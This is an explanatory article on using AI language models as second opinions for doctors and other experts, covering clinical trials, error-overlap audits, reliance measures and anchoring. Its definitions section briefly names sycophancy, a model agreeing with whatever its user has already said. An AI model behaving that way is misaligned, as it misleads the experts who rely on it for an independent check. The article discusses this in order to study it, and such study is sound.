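# AI models as second opinions in scientific and expert work: benefits, limits and oversight

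## What an AI second opinion is and how to tell whether it helps

A second opinion is a judgment on a case in addition to that of the responsible expert, who is free to reject it. Doctors, scientists and lawyers have long asked colleagues for second opinions, and many now ask large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These are foundation models, which *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as models trained on broad data and used as a base for many different tasks. The same model can therefore comment on both a biopsy report and a lease.

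Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer, a Kenyan practitioner with three years of medical training who sees patients on her own. She saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A language model was checking her notes in the background, and an alert on her screen advised her to examine his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. Njeri said the boy would otherwise have just gone home.

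That visit illustrates most of the subject's terms. Njeri was the unaided expert before she saw the yellow box and the assisted expert afterward. The model working from the notes without her is the model alone. The specialist's finding is the reference standard, the independent answer used to score both her and the model. If the boy's heart had been sound, the box would have been a false alarm, a warning about something that is correct. If the model had raised no alert, it and Njeri would have made a shared error, which neither could have corrected for the other. Complementarity is the extent to which the expert and the model err on different cases, and a second opinion helps little without it.

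Advice can also do harm. If the box had been wrong and Njeri had followed it against her own correct judgment, she would have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and it affects both people and models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user has said or seems to want. For example, a model might endorse "cold" only because it was already in the note.

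### Why professions pay for a second look

Second opinions are most systematic in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, as the *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes, though several countries lack the radiologists to keep this up. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures the benefit. Across 99,013 mammograms, the first reader called back 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. A second reader, who did not know the first one's verdict, called back another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The other 530 women were recalled without a cancer being found. About one in five of the first reader's recalls found a cancer, compared with fewer than one in seven of the second reader's additional recalls.

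Pathologists re-examine tissue less uniformly. According to *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer*, a second review usually happens because a treating doctor or tumour board asks for one, or because a specialist centre reviews every referred case before treatment. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites a review of 116 studies in which the median rate of disagreement between the first and second pathologist was 18.3% overall and 5.9% for major disagreements. The studies used 81 different definitions of a major disagreement, so the second figure is less reliable than it looks.

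Journals send papers to referees for much the same reason, and referees miss a lot. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 on average. A second opinion can therefore be useful without being perfect. Human second opinions are also often slow or unavailable, while the Nairobi tool cost about four US cents per patient.

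### Four roles for the model

The first version of that tool gave advice only on request. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, put a button in the medical record that clinicians could press when they wanted comment. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits during 2024, though the share rose from 4% to 47% over the eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. This weakness is built into advice on request, because an expert who is confidently wrong, as Njeri was when she thought she was looking at a cold, sees no reason to ask.

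Penda then rebuilt the tool as a silent checker that runs on every case and interrupts only when it detects a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour. Green is a tick, yellow is an advisory the clinician may open, and red is a pop-up she must acknowledge before going on. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common to act on. The team loosened the threshold because clinicians who get too many alerts start to ignore them.

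A second reader examines every case in a series, after or alongside the first reader, and gives a verdict on each. It differs from a silent checker in that its "normal" verdicts count as much as its "abnormal" ones. The role also needs a rule for disagreement. In the most common design in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, software replaces one of the two radiologists, and a human specialist settles disagreements between the software and the remaining radiologist. A simpler design omits the specialist and recalls every woman flagged by either the software or the radiologist.

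The last role is the critic, which looks for errors in the expert's own answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested a version on 140 lay people who sorted short news items into categories. People alone were right about 80% of the time, and the two models used were right 90% and 65% of the time. With the better model, a plain recommendation gave the best results. With the weaker one, participants relied less on wrong advice when the system set out evidence for and against each option, or argued against their choice, than when it recommended an answer. The critic in this experiment had to object every time, even when the underlying model agreed with the participant, and with the weaker model it also led people to reject more good advice. These were small models and easy tasks, so the result only hints at how to design such systems, but a model told to find fault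 can be expected to find some in sound work.

In all four roles an expert also judges the case, whereas handing the task to the model removes that judgment. In some of the screening designs in the same review, the software clears the 20% to 70% of examinations it scores as lowest risk, depending on the study, and no radiologist looks at them, so those women get only the software's opinion. A clinician who stops thinking when the tick turns green has also handed over the task, even if the protocol still calls for their own judgment.

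### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Suppose a model checks 1,000 clinical notes, of which 100 contain a serious error. The numbers are invented.

| | Model raises an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note contains a serious error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Note is sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound notes that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The other 90 sound notes produce false alarms, so a clinician who opens an alert finds a real error about 47% of the time (80 of 170). That figure depends heavily on how common errors are. With 10 errors in 1,000 notes and the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones.

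Neither measure captures complementarity. If the expert misses 30 of the 100 errors, a model with 80% sensitivity could miss 20 of those 30, leaving 20 errors that neither catches, or it could catch all 30, leaving none.

Both measures also depend on the reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 British mammograms and reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for the software and 43.7% for the first human reader, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2% respectively. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a much higher sensitivity, 73.8%, for ordinary double reading in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial. Two readers catch more cancers than one, but much of the gap probably comes from how misses were counted. The British study followed women for 39 months, and with longer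 follow-up, more later cancers count as misses.

### Why the comparison needs three arms

A test of a second opinion has to measure the unaided expert, the model alone and the assisted expert on the same kind of case. The advice helps if assisted experts do better than unaided ones. Comparing assisted experts with the model alone shows whether they make full use of the advice and whether their own judgment adds anything to it.

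Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, measured all three. They gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them nephrologists, and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Unaided doctors were right 37.2% of the time. Doctors who could revise their answers after seeing a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 were right 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. Without the model-alone arm, the trial would have shown a gain of about 20 points but not that the assisted doctors still scored about 20 points below GPT-5. Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

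The separate unaided group also matters because a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the gain, putting it at 32 points. Doctors in the assisted group scored only 25.4% before they saw the suggestion, while doctors who worked without AI scored 37.2%. Perhaps people put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Assisted people beat unaided people by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, where g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations). Only 171 of the comparisons, about one in eleven, also tested the AI alone. In those, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The effects varied widely between experiments, and the few that tested the AI alone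 may not be typical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same distinction to research. It calls improving on the unaided human "augmentation" and beating both the human and the AI "synergy".

A higher score for the model alone doesn't mean the expert should step aside, because written cases include everything a doctor has already gathered and sorted. In Nairobi, the model could point to a fast heart rate in the notes, but Njeri had to use the stethoscope. A fair test of the model alone would give it only the information it would have in practice, and tests based on written cases seldom do this.

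### Notes, decisions and outcomes

Even a well-controlled comparison can measure the wrong thing. A second opinion may improve process measures (the record of the work and the decision) or the outcome (the patient's recovery), but success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of the Nairobi tool, found better notes and treatment plans but no significant change in treatment failure.

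Human second opinions can also change treatment more often than they improve symptoms. In a lecture titled *Towards an AI Second Opinion*, the physician Adam Rodman cites a small study from Utrecht in which a second opinion in internal medicine led to a new treatment for 56% of patients and a new diagnosis for 13%, while symptoms improved in 28%. A changed decision is evidence that the adviser had influence, but evaluators still have to show that the change was for the better.

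Researchers measure process because outcomes are slow and often rare. Sánchez reports that in one colonoscopy trial, detection software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer. Process results are still useful because a tool that changes no decisions cannot change outcomes. The stages are similar outside medicine, where a referee's report may be more thorough without the editor's decision being any sounder.

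### General models and single-purpose detectors

General models are strong at diagnosis in late 2026, at least in simulations. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which runs on general language models, solved 83% of a set of complex cases in a simulation. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that it was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost. Published field results tend to describe models that are already out of date. The Nairobi trial, for example, used GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024.

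Much of the evidence about second readers comes from specialised detectors rather than language models. The software in MASAI was Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images. It only scores mammograms for the risk of cancer, so one can set a threshold for the score and fill in a table like the one above. A language model returns a paragraph, and someone has to decide whether that paragraph identified the error. Its behaviour also depends on written instructions that anyone can edit and on a model that the operator can replace, though Korom and colleagues count easy replacement as an advantage of their design. However, a language model can take in a whole case history and comment on problems that nobody listed in advance. Specialised networks remain better at some narrow tasks, such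 as outlining structures in breast ultrasound and brain scans, where Muneer and colleagues found in 2025 that they were still more accurate than general ones.

Sánchez concludes that AI assistance improves detection but has not improved open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis rests on a single randomised trial with GPT-4, in which doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The kidney trial, which Sánchez does not discuss, also tested open-ended diagnosis and found a clear gain. One difference is that the kidney trial showed every doctor in the assisted group a ready-made suggestion, whereas the GPT-4 trial gave doctors access to the model and left them to consult it.

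## Measuring whether the model catches the errors the expert makes

A second opinion can correct only the errors that it does not share with the expert, and a model's accuracy score does not show how many those are. Two readers who each miss 10% of cases would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but readers who work separately can still make the same errors. Some software engineers built safety systems on the assumption that separate work produces independent errors. They had separate teams write the same program, ran the versions side by side and treated agreement as a sign that the output was correct. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

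In one experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, 23 of the programs gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

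Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both universities, which are on opposite sides of the country. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Supporters of the technique disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

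A doctor and a language model have less in common than two programming students, so there is some reason to hope that their errors overlap less. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that doctors err when they are tired or have just seen a similar patient. Models invent facts, and their accuracy can shift when the same information is presented in a different order. But models also learn from text that people wrote, and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead people. Both can get an unusual case wrong, for different reasons. In mammography, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are difficult for software too. The overlap in errors therefore needs to be measured for each task and each model.

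### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital make this measurement on its own cases before it adopts a model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing anything from the model. Evaluators then run the model on the same information, having fixed the version they intend to use, and score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Every case ends up in one of four groups:

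- Both are right.
- Only the expert is wrong (an expert-only error), so the model could rescue the case.
- Only the model is wrong (a model-only error), so the model could mislead the expert.
- Both are wrong (a shared error).

Clinicians must answer before they see the model's answer, because afterwards they no longer count as unaided experts. The model must not see the clinician's answer either. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

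The choice of reference standard matters most for errors that the expert and the model share. If the standard is the opinion of colleagues who would have made the same mistake, the audit will count these errors as correct answers. They are more likely to show up if the standard is a biopsy or the later course of the illness.

Evaluators should then break the counts down by type of case, since shared errors may be harmless in one group and serious in another. A hospital might find that the model catches most of the drug interactions its doctors miss but makes the same errors they do on unusual presentations. It could then use the model only to check for drug interactions. Amoei and colleagues also want a separate, stricter limit on shared errors that could cause serious harm.

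All this is still a proposal. Amoei and colleagues know of no one who has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. Their worked example uses invented numbers.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

In the example, evaluators audit 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of them, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
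|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Expert wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The expert is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. The audit found 15 in 1,000, which is 2.1 times as many.

A correlation coefficient called phi expresses the same overlap on a different scale. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when expert and model err on exactly the same cases. With *e* for the expert's error rate, *m* for the model's and *s* for the share of cases that both get wrong,

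φ = (*s* − *em*) / √[*e*(1 − *e*) *m*(1 − *m*)]

Here that is (0.015 − 0.0071) / 0.077, or about 0.10.

A phi of 0.10 sounds negligible and "2.1 times as many" sounds alarming, although both describe the same 15 cases that the expert and the model both got wrong. The raw counts are easier to interpret. The model was right on 80 of the expert's 95 errors, or 84%. If its errors had been independent of the expert's, it would have been right on about 88, so the overlap reduces the number of possible corrections by about eight.

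Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse any model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. In the example, the limit is 0.86% of cases. The observed rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. The model fails because the lower end of the interval is just above the limit.

Passing is much harder than failing, because shared errors are rare. A pair passes only if the whole interval lies below 0.86%. With 1,000 cases, that requires two shared errors or fewer, but a pair with perfectly independent errors would average seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass just 3% of 1,000-case audits and only 60% of 20,000-case audits. Most of the other audits would be inconclusive, and the hospital would then have to judge more cases or restrict how it uses the model. A busy clinic network may well see 20,000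 patients in a month, but few hospitals could afford to have someone establish the right answer for each one.

This is a serious problem for the threshold, but less so for the audit as a whole. Hospitals need to know how many of their experts' errors the model would catch, and they can estimate that fairly well from 1,000 cases without proving that errors are independent. The 84% in the example has a confidence interval of about 76% to 90%.

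The ratio can also favour the wrong model. A much worse model that is wrong in 30% of cases, independently of the expert, would comfortably meet the 1.2 limit in a large enough audit. Yet it would catch only 70% of the expert's errors, and in about 270 of every 1,000 cases it would give wrong advice to an expert who was right. Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough, and this example shows why a hospital should never use the overlap test alone.

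### From overlap to the assisted expert's error rate

The four counts show how much an expert could gain by always knowing when to believe the model. Real experts sometimes reject good advice and accept bad advice. Let *a* be the chance that the expert adopts the model's answer when only the model is right, and *b* the chance that the expert adopts it when only the expert is right. In the example, the assisted expert's error rate, as a percentage of all cases, is

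1.5 + 8.0(1 − *a*) + 6.0*b* = 9.5 − 8.0*a* + 6.0*b*

The 1.5 stands for the shared errors. The next term counts the errors that the model could have corrected but the expert kept, and the last counts the new errors that come from following wrong advice. The same model can then give very different results:

| *a* | *b* | Assisted expert's error rate | Compared with the expert (9.5%) and the model (7.5%) |
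|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.9% | Better than either alone |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.1% | Better than the expert, worse than the model |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 10.1% | Worse than both |

Assisted experts do better than they would unaided if they accept a larger number of good corrections than bad ones (8.0*a* > 6.0*b*). Doing better than the model alone is harder, because they must also reject a larger number of bad corrections than good ones (6.0(1 − *b*) > 8.0(1 − *a*)). An expert who can't tell good corrections from bad accepts both at the same rate (*a* = *b*) and has an error rate of 9.5 − 2.0*a*, which never falls below the model's 7.5%. Such an expert would do best to accept every correction, which gives the same result as using the model alone.

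In the kidney trial described earlier, doctors accepted 85 of the 178 corrections that GPT-5 offered them, so *a* was about 0.48 and 93 errors remained. Only 69 of their first answers had been right, so there were at most 69 cases in which they could have kept a right answer by rejecting a wrong suggestion. Even rejecting every wrong suggestion could not have made up for the 93 missed corrections, so these doctors needed to accept more of the good advice. Other groups accept too much bad advice. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

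Researchers already measure both quantities under other names. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures *a* as "relative positive AI reliance", the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which people switched to the right answer. It measures 1 − *b* as "relative positive self-reliance", the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which people kept their answer. Both measures require a record of the person's first answer.

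Simpler measures, such as agreement rates and experts' reported trust in the model, can mislead. An expert who agrees with the model 95% of the time may be deferring to it, or may just be right on the same cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on advice when they should. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which used novices. A hospital that wants *a* and *b* for its own doctors will usually have to measure them itself, by repeating the audit with doctors who can see the model's advice.

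The formula assumes that shared errors stay uncorrected. This is safe when expert and model give the same wrong answer, because nothing prompts anyone to look again. When they give different wrong answers, the disagreement might lead the expert to re-examine the patient and find the right answer. The formula also assumes that experts work just as carefully when they know advice is coming. The weak first answers in the kidney trial give some reason to doubt that.

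### How much experts and models overlap

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors and language models on the same 2,133 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, along with 40,762 answers from physicians, most of them still in training. The researchers asked each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for its five most likely diagnoses in each case.

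Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models left it off in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases a physician missed. So each could correct a good part of the other's errors, but far from all.

The errors were not independent. For the model with the fewest misses, the figures imply that both it and the physician missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if their errors were independent. The ratio of 1.4 is lower than the 2.1 in the invented example, but phi is about 0.3, three times as high as in that example. The two measures disagree because the ratio has little room to rise when both sides err often. If a physician misses half of all cases, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if all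 the model's errors fall among those cases. Ratios are therefore comparable only between tasks with similar error rates, and a limit of 1.2 would mean something different for these difficult cases than for routine ones.

Zöller and colleagues also found that when a physician and a model were both wrong, they named the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models that were both wrong. In some of these cases, the physician and the model would therefore disagree, which gives a careful doctor a chance to reconsider.

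A weighted vote between one physician and one model was more accurate than either alone. Software counted the votes and no physician read a model's answer, so no physician could reject good advice or accept bad advice. The result shows how much accuracy a fixed rule can gain from the differences between their errors. A doctor who reads the advice may do better or worse than the rule. Zöller and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound, because the platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to ordinary ones.

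The models in that study are old, and newer, better ones leave fewer errors for a doctor to catch. The remaining errors may also be the ones that doctors make. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with five AI systems on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The systems were Doctorina, a medical product, and four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Doctorina's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases and the physicians' in 57%. All five systems got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. If the physicians' errors had been unrelated to the models', their 43% error rate would lead one to expect three or four such cases at most.

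The study had only eight cases, each seen by only one or two physicians, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina. Some of the reference diagnoses may also have been wrong. When every doctor and every model rejects the reference diagnosis, evaluators should check it before counting the case as a shared error.

Asking a second model is cheaper than asking a person, but it may add less. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer from three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which side to believe would have scored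 78%. Correctness was less correlated between people and models (phi = 0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (phi = 0.60), so the people were the more useful complement even though they were not experts.

Much of that advantage disappeared when the raters had help from a model. Without help, they were right on about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw a short list of Sonnet's suggested answers first, the share fell to about 21%. A second method of assistance, which used Gemini, produced a similar drop. Shi and colleagues did not design these as randomised comparisons, so something else may explain part of the difference. Still, an audit of unaided experts can overstate how many of a model's errors they will catch when working with it.

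### Whether pairs beat their better member

Even when a model and an expert make different errors, the expert may not make use of the difference. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI systems older than today's language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

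The average conceals two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which the same design and an equally accurate AI served for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
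| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, and simple arithmetic suggests the same pattern. When the AI is much stronger, it can correct many of people's errors and makes few errors for them to catch, so they have to accept nearly all of its good advice just to match it. When people are stronger, they only have to gain more from the advice than they lose to improve on their own performance.

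Vaccaro and colleagues found the same overall pattern in their 2026 analysis of generative AI, which draws on almost entirely different papers. The shortfall against the better member shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That is only a correlation, but it fits the older analysis, in which more than 95% of the systems had a person make the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with a second opinion.

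Second opinions from a model can still be useful. In many professions, law or prudence rules out leaving the decision to a model, so the practical alternative is an expert working alone, and the evidence suggests that experts do better on average with a model's help. But if the model is already better than the expert, the pair probably won't outperform the model alone.

Pooled evidence on doctors who use language models is thin. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, only two of which could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. Assisted clinicians were right 1.59 times as often as unaided ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74. The data are therefore compatible with assistance making correct answers twelve times rarer or more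 than thirty times as common. Neither extreme is plausible, but the interval is this wide because two studies give almost no information about how much results vary from one setting to another.

Scores that combined diagnosis and treatment decisions, again from two studies, improved by an average of 4.88 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 9.12. But Wang and colleagues would expect the result of a new study to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital can't infer much about its own doctors from the average. In studies that also tested the model alone, the assisted clinicians did not always beat it.

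## Choosing who judges first and what the model shows

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%.

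It is unclear why such a strong model helped so little. The researchers lost three of the 25 chat logs, but every physician in the other 22 consulted GPT-4, so they did not simply ignore it.

The 92% is GPT-4's score on a form with several parts, not the share of diagnoses it got right. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know who had written the answers scored every part. Thorough answers score well on a form like this, and language models produce them easily, which may explain some of GPT-4's lead. Memorization probably does not explain any of it, because nobody had ever published the cases.

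### Why access alone did little

Goh and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain part of the gap. They had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds and gave it each case in full, whereas the physicians had no training in how to use it. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (2025) uses interviews and trial chat logs to describe what physicians type. Some paste in the whole case, some paste parts of it, and others summarise it in their own words or just ask a brief question. If a physician asks only about the disease she already suspects, the model will answer about that disease and can't point out a clue she left out.

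Physicians could also consult GPT-4 as little as they liked. An ordinary chatbot answers the question it gets and does not offer a separate assessment of the case to compare with the doctor's. Goh and colleagues suggest that a model might help more if it pointed out findings that do not fit the doctor's diagnoses.

Physicians may also see good advice and not believe it. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, interviewed 22 physicians who had worked through three mock cases with ChatGPT. The physicians said they filtered its output through what they already knew, and they trusted it only as far as that knowledge allowed. This is a reasonable defence against invented facts, but it also screens out advice on matters the physician knows little about, where a second opinion is most useful.

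### The same cases with a fixed order

Several of the same researchers then tried a more structured arrangement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases, form and scoring with 70 new physicians, 39 of them still in training. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner, without retraining it. Every physician was supposed to paste in the whole case, so the model no longer depended on what the physician thought to ask.

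The trial compared using the model before and after physicians answered on their own. In the model-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the model-second group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and either kept or revised what they had written.

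The system also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions in a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the clinician, the model or both), and a short critique with the evidence on each side. The model-second group got the synthesis straight away, and the model-first group could ask for it. Everyone could then discuss the case with the model.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
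| Physicians with the model second | 82% |
| Physicians with the model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both orders clearly beat conventional resources, but neither beat the model alone. Model-first scored three points higher than model-second, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't rule out a smaller advantage for either order.

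Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the form that matter most to a patient, were 8.9% higher with the model first than with the model second (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). This result is weaker than it looks because it comes from a simple test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four, and because it was one of several secondary comparisons.

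In the model-second group, the researchers could also see how the advice changed each answer. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). More than half of the improved cases gained at least two points on a four-point scale, while 11 of the 12 worsened cases lost only one. The gains in score outweighed the losses, but the scores do not measure whether a patient would have been harmed. The model-first group was slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, but that difference could be due to chance.

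### What the trial can and cannot show

The two gains over conventional resources come from different kinds of comparison. The 75% is the average of the first answers in the model-second group, so the rise to 82% compares physicians with themselves, which removes differences in skill. However, no separate group worked without expecting help. Unaided physicians in the 2023 trial had scored a median of 74% on the same cases, so the weak first answers of the kidney trial seem not to have recurred here. Some of the rise may still come from taking a second look, which could have helped a little even without a model.

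The model-first figure of 85% comes from different physicians, so it partly reflects who happened to be in that group. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one order or the other, which can make chance differences between the groups larger than if they had assigned each person separately.

The trial used only six cases, which is a small number to generalise from. All six were written summaries, so the trial did not test whether either order helps a doctor decide what to ask or examine.

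It is also hard to say why this trial succeeded where the earlier one had failed, because several things changed at once. Physicians in the new trial had to enter the full case and see a full answer, and they also got a synthesis. They were more used to AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. A better model does not explain the difference, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials.

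The kidney trial suggests that much of the benefit may have come from requiring doctors to see a full answer. Bentegeac and colleagues think the trial's fixed suggestions may have encouraged doctors to consider them deliberately. They also note that the unaided doctors had no competing resources, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would have in a comparison with doctors using a search engine.

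### How the expert anchors on the model

Each order creates its own anchoring problem. When the model goes first, the expert may anchor on its answer.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of who judges first. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an image-recognition system's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the results and could change their minds. The system gave each finding a confidence score and added a red flag to those scoring 60% or more.

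The flag makes anchoring visible because the system scores findings just below and just above the 60% threshold almost the same. Radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who had judged first reported 25% and 40%, so the flag still influenced them, but less.

Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the system's results were misled less often by its errors, but they also benefited less from its correct answers. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, they were right 66% of the time when the system was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its results from the start. When the system was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups and below the system's 94%. The order made very little difference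 for critical findings, perhaps because radiologists look more carefully when an animal's life is at stake.

The radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the system had disagreed. They also rated the system's help as less useful. Judging first did not take noticeably longer.

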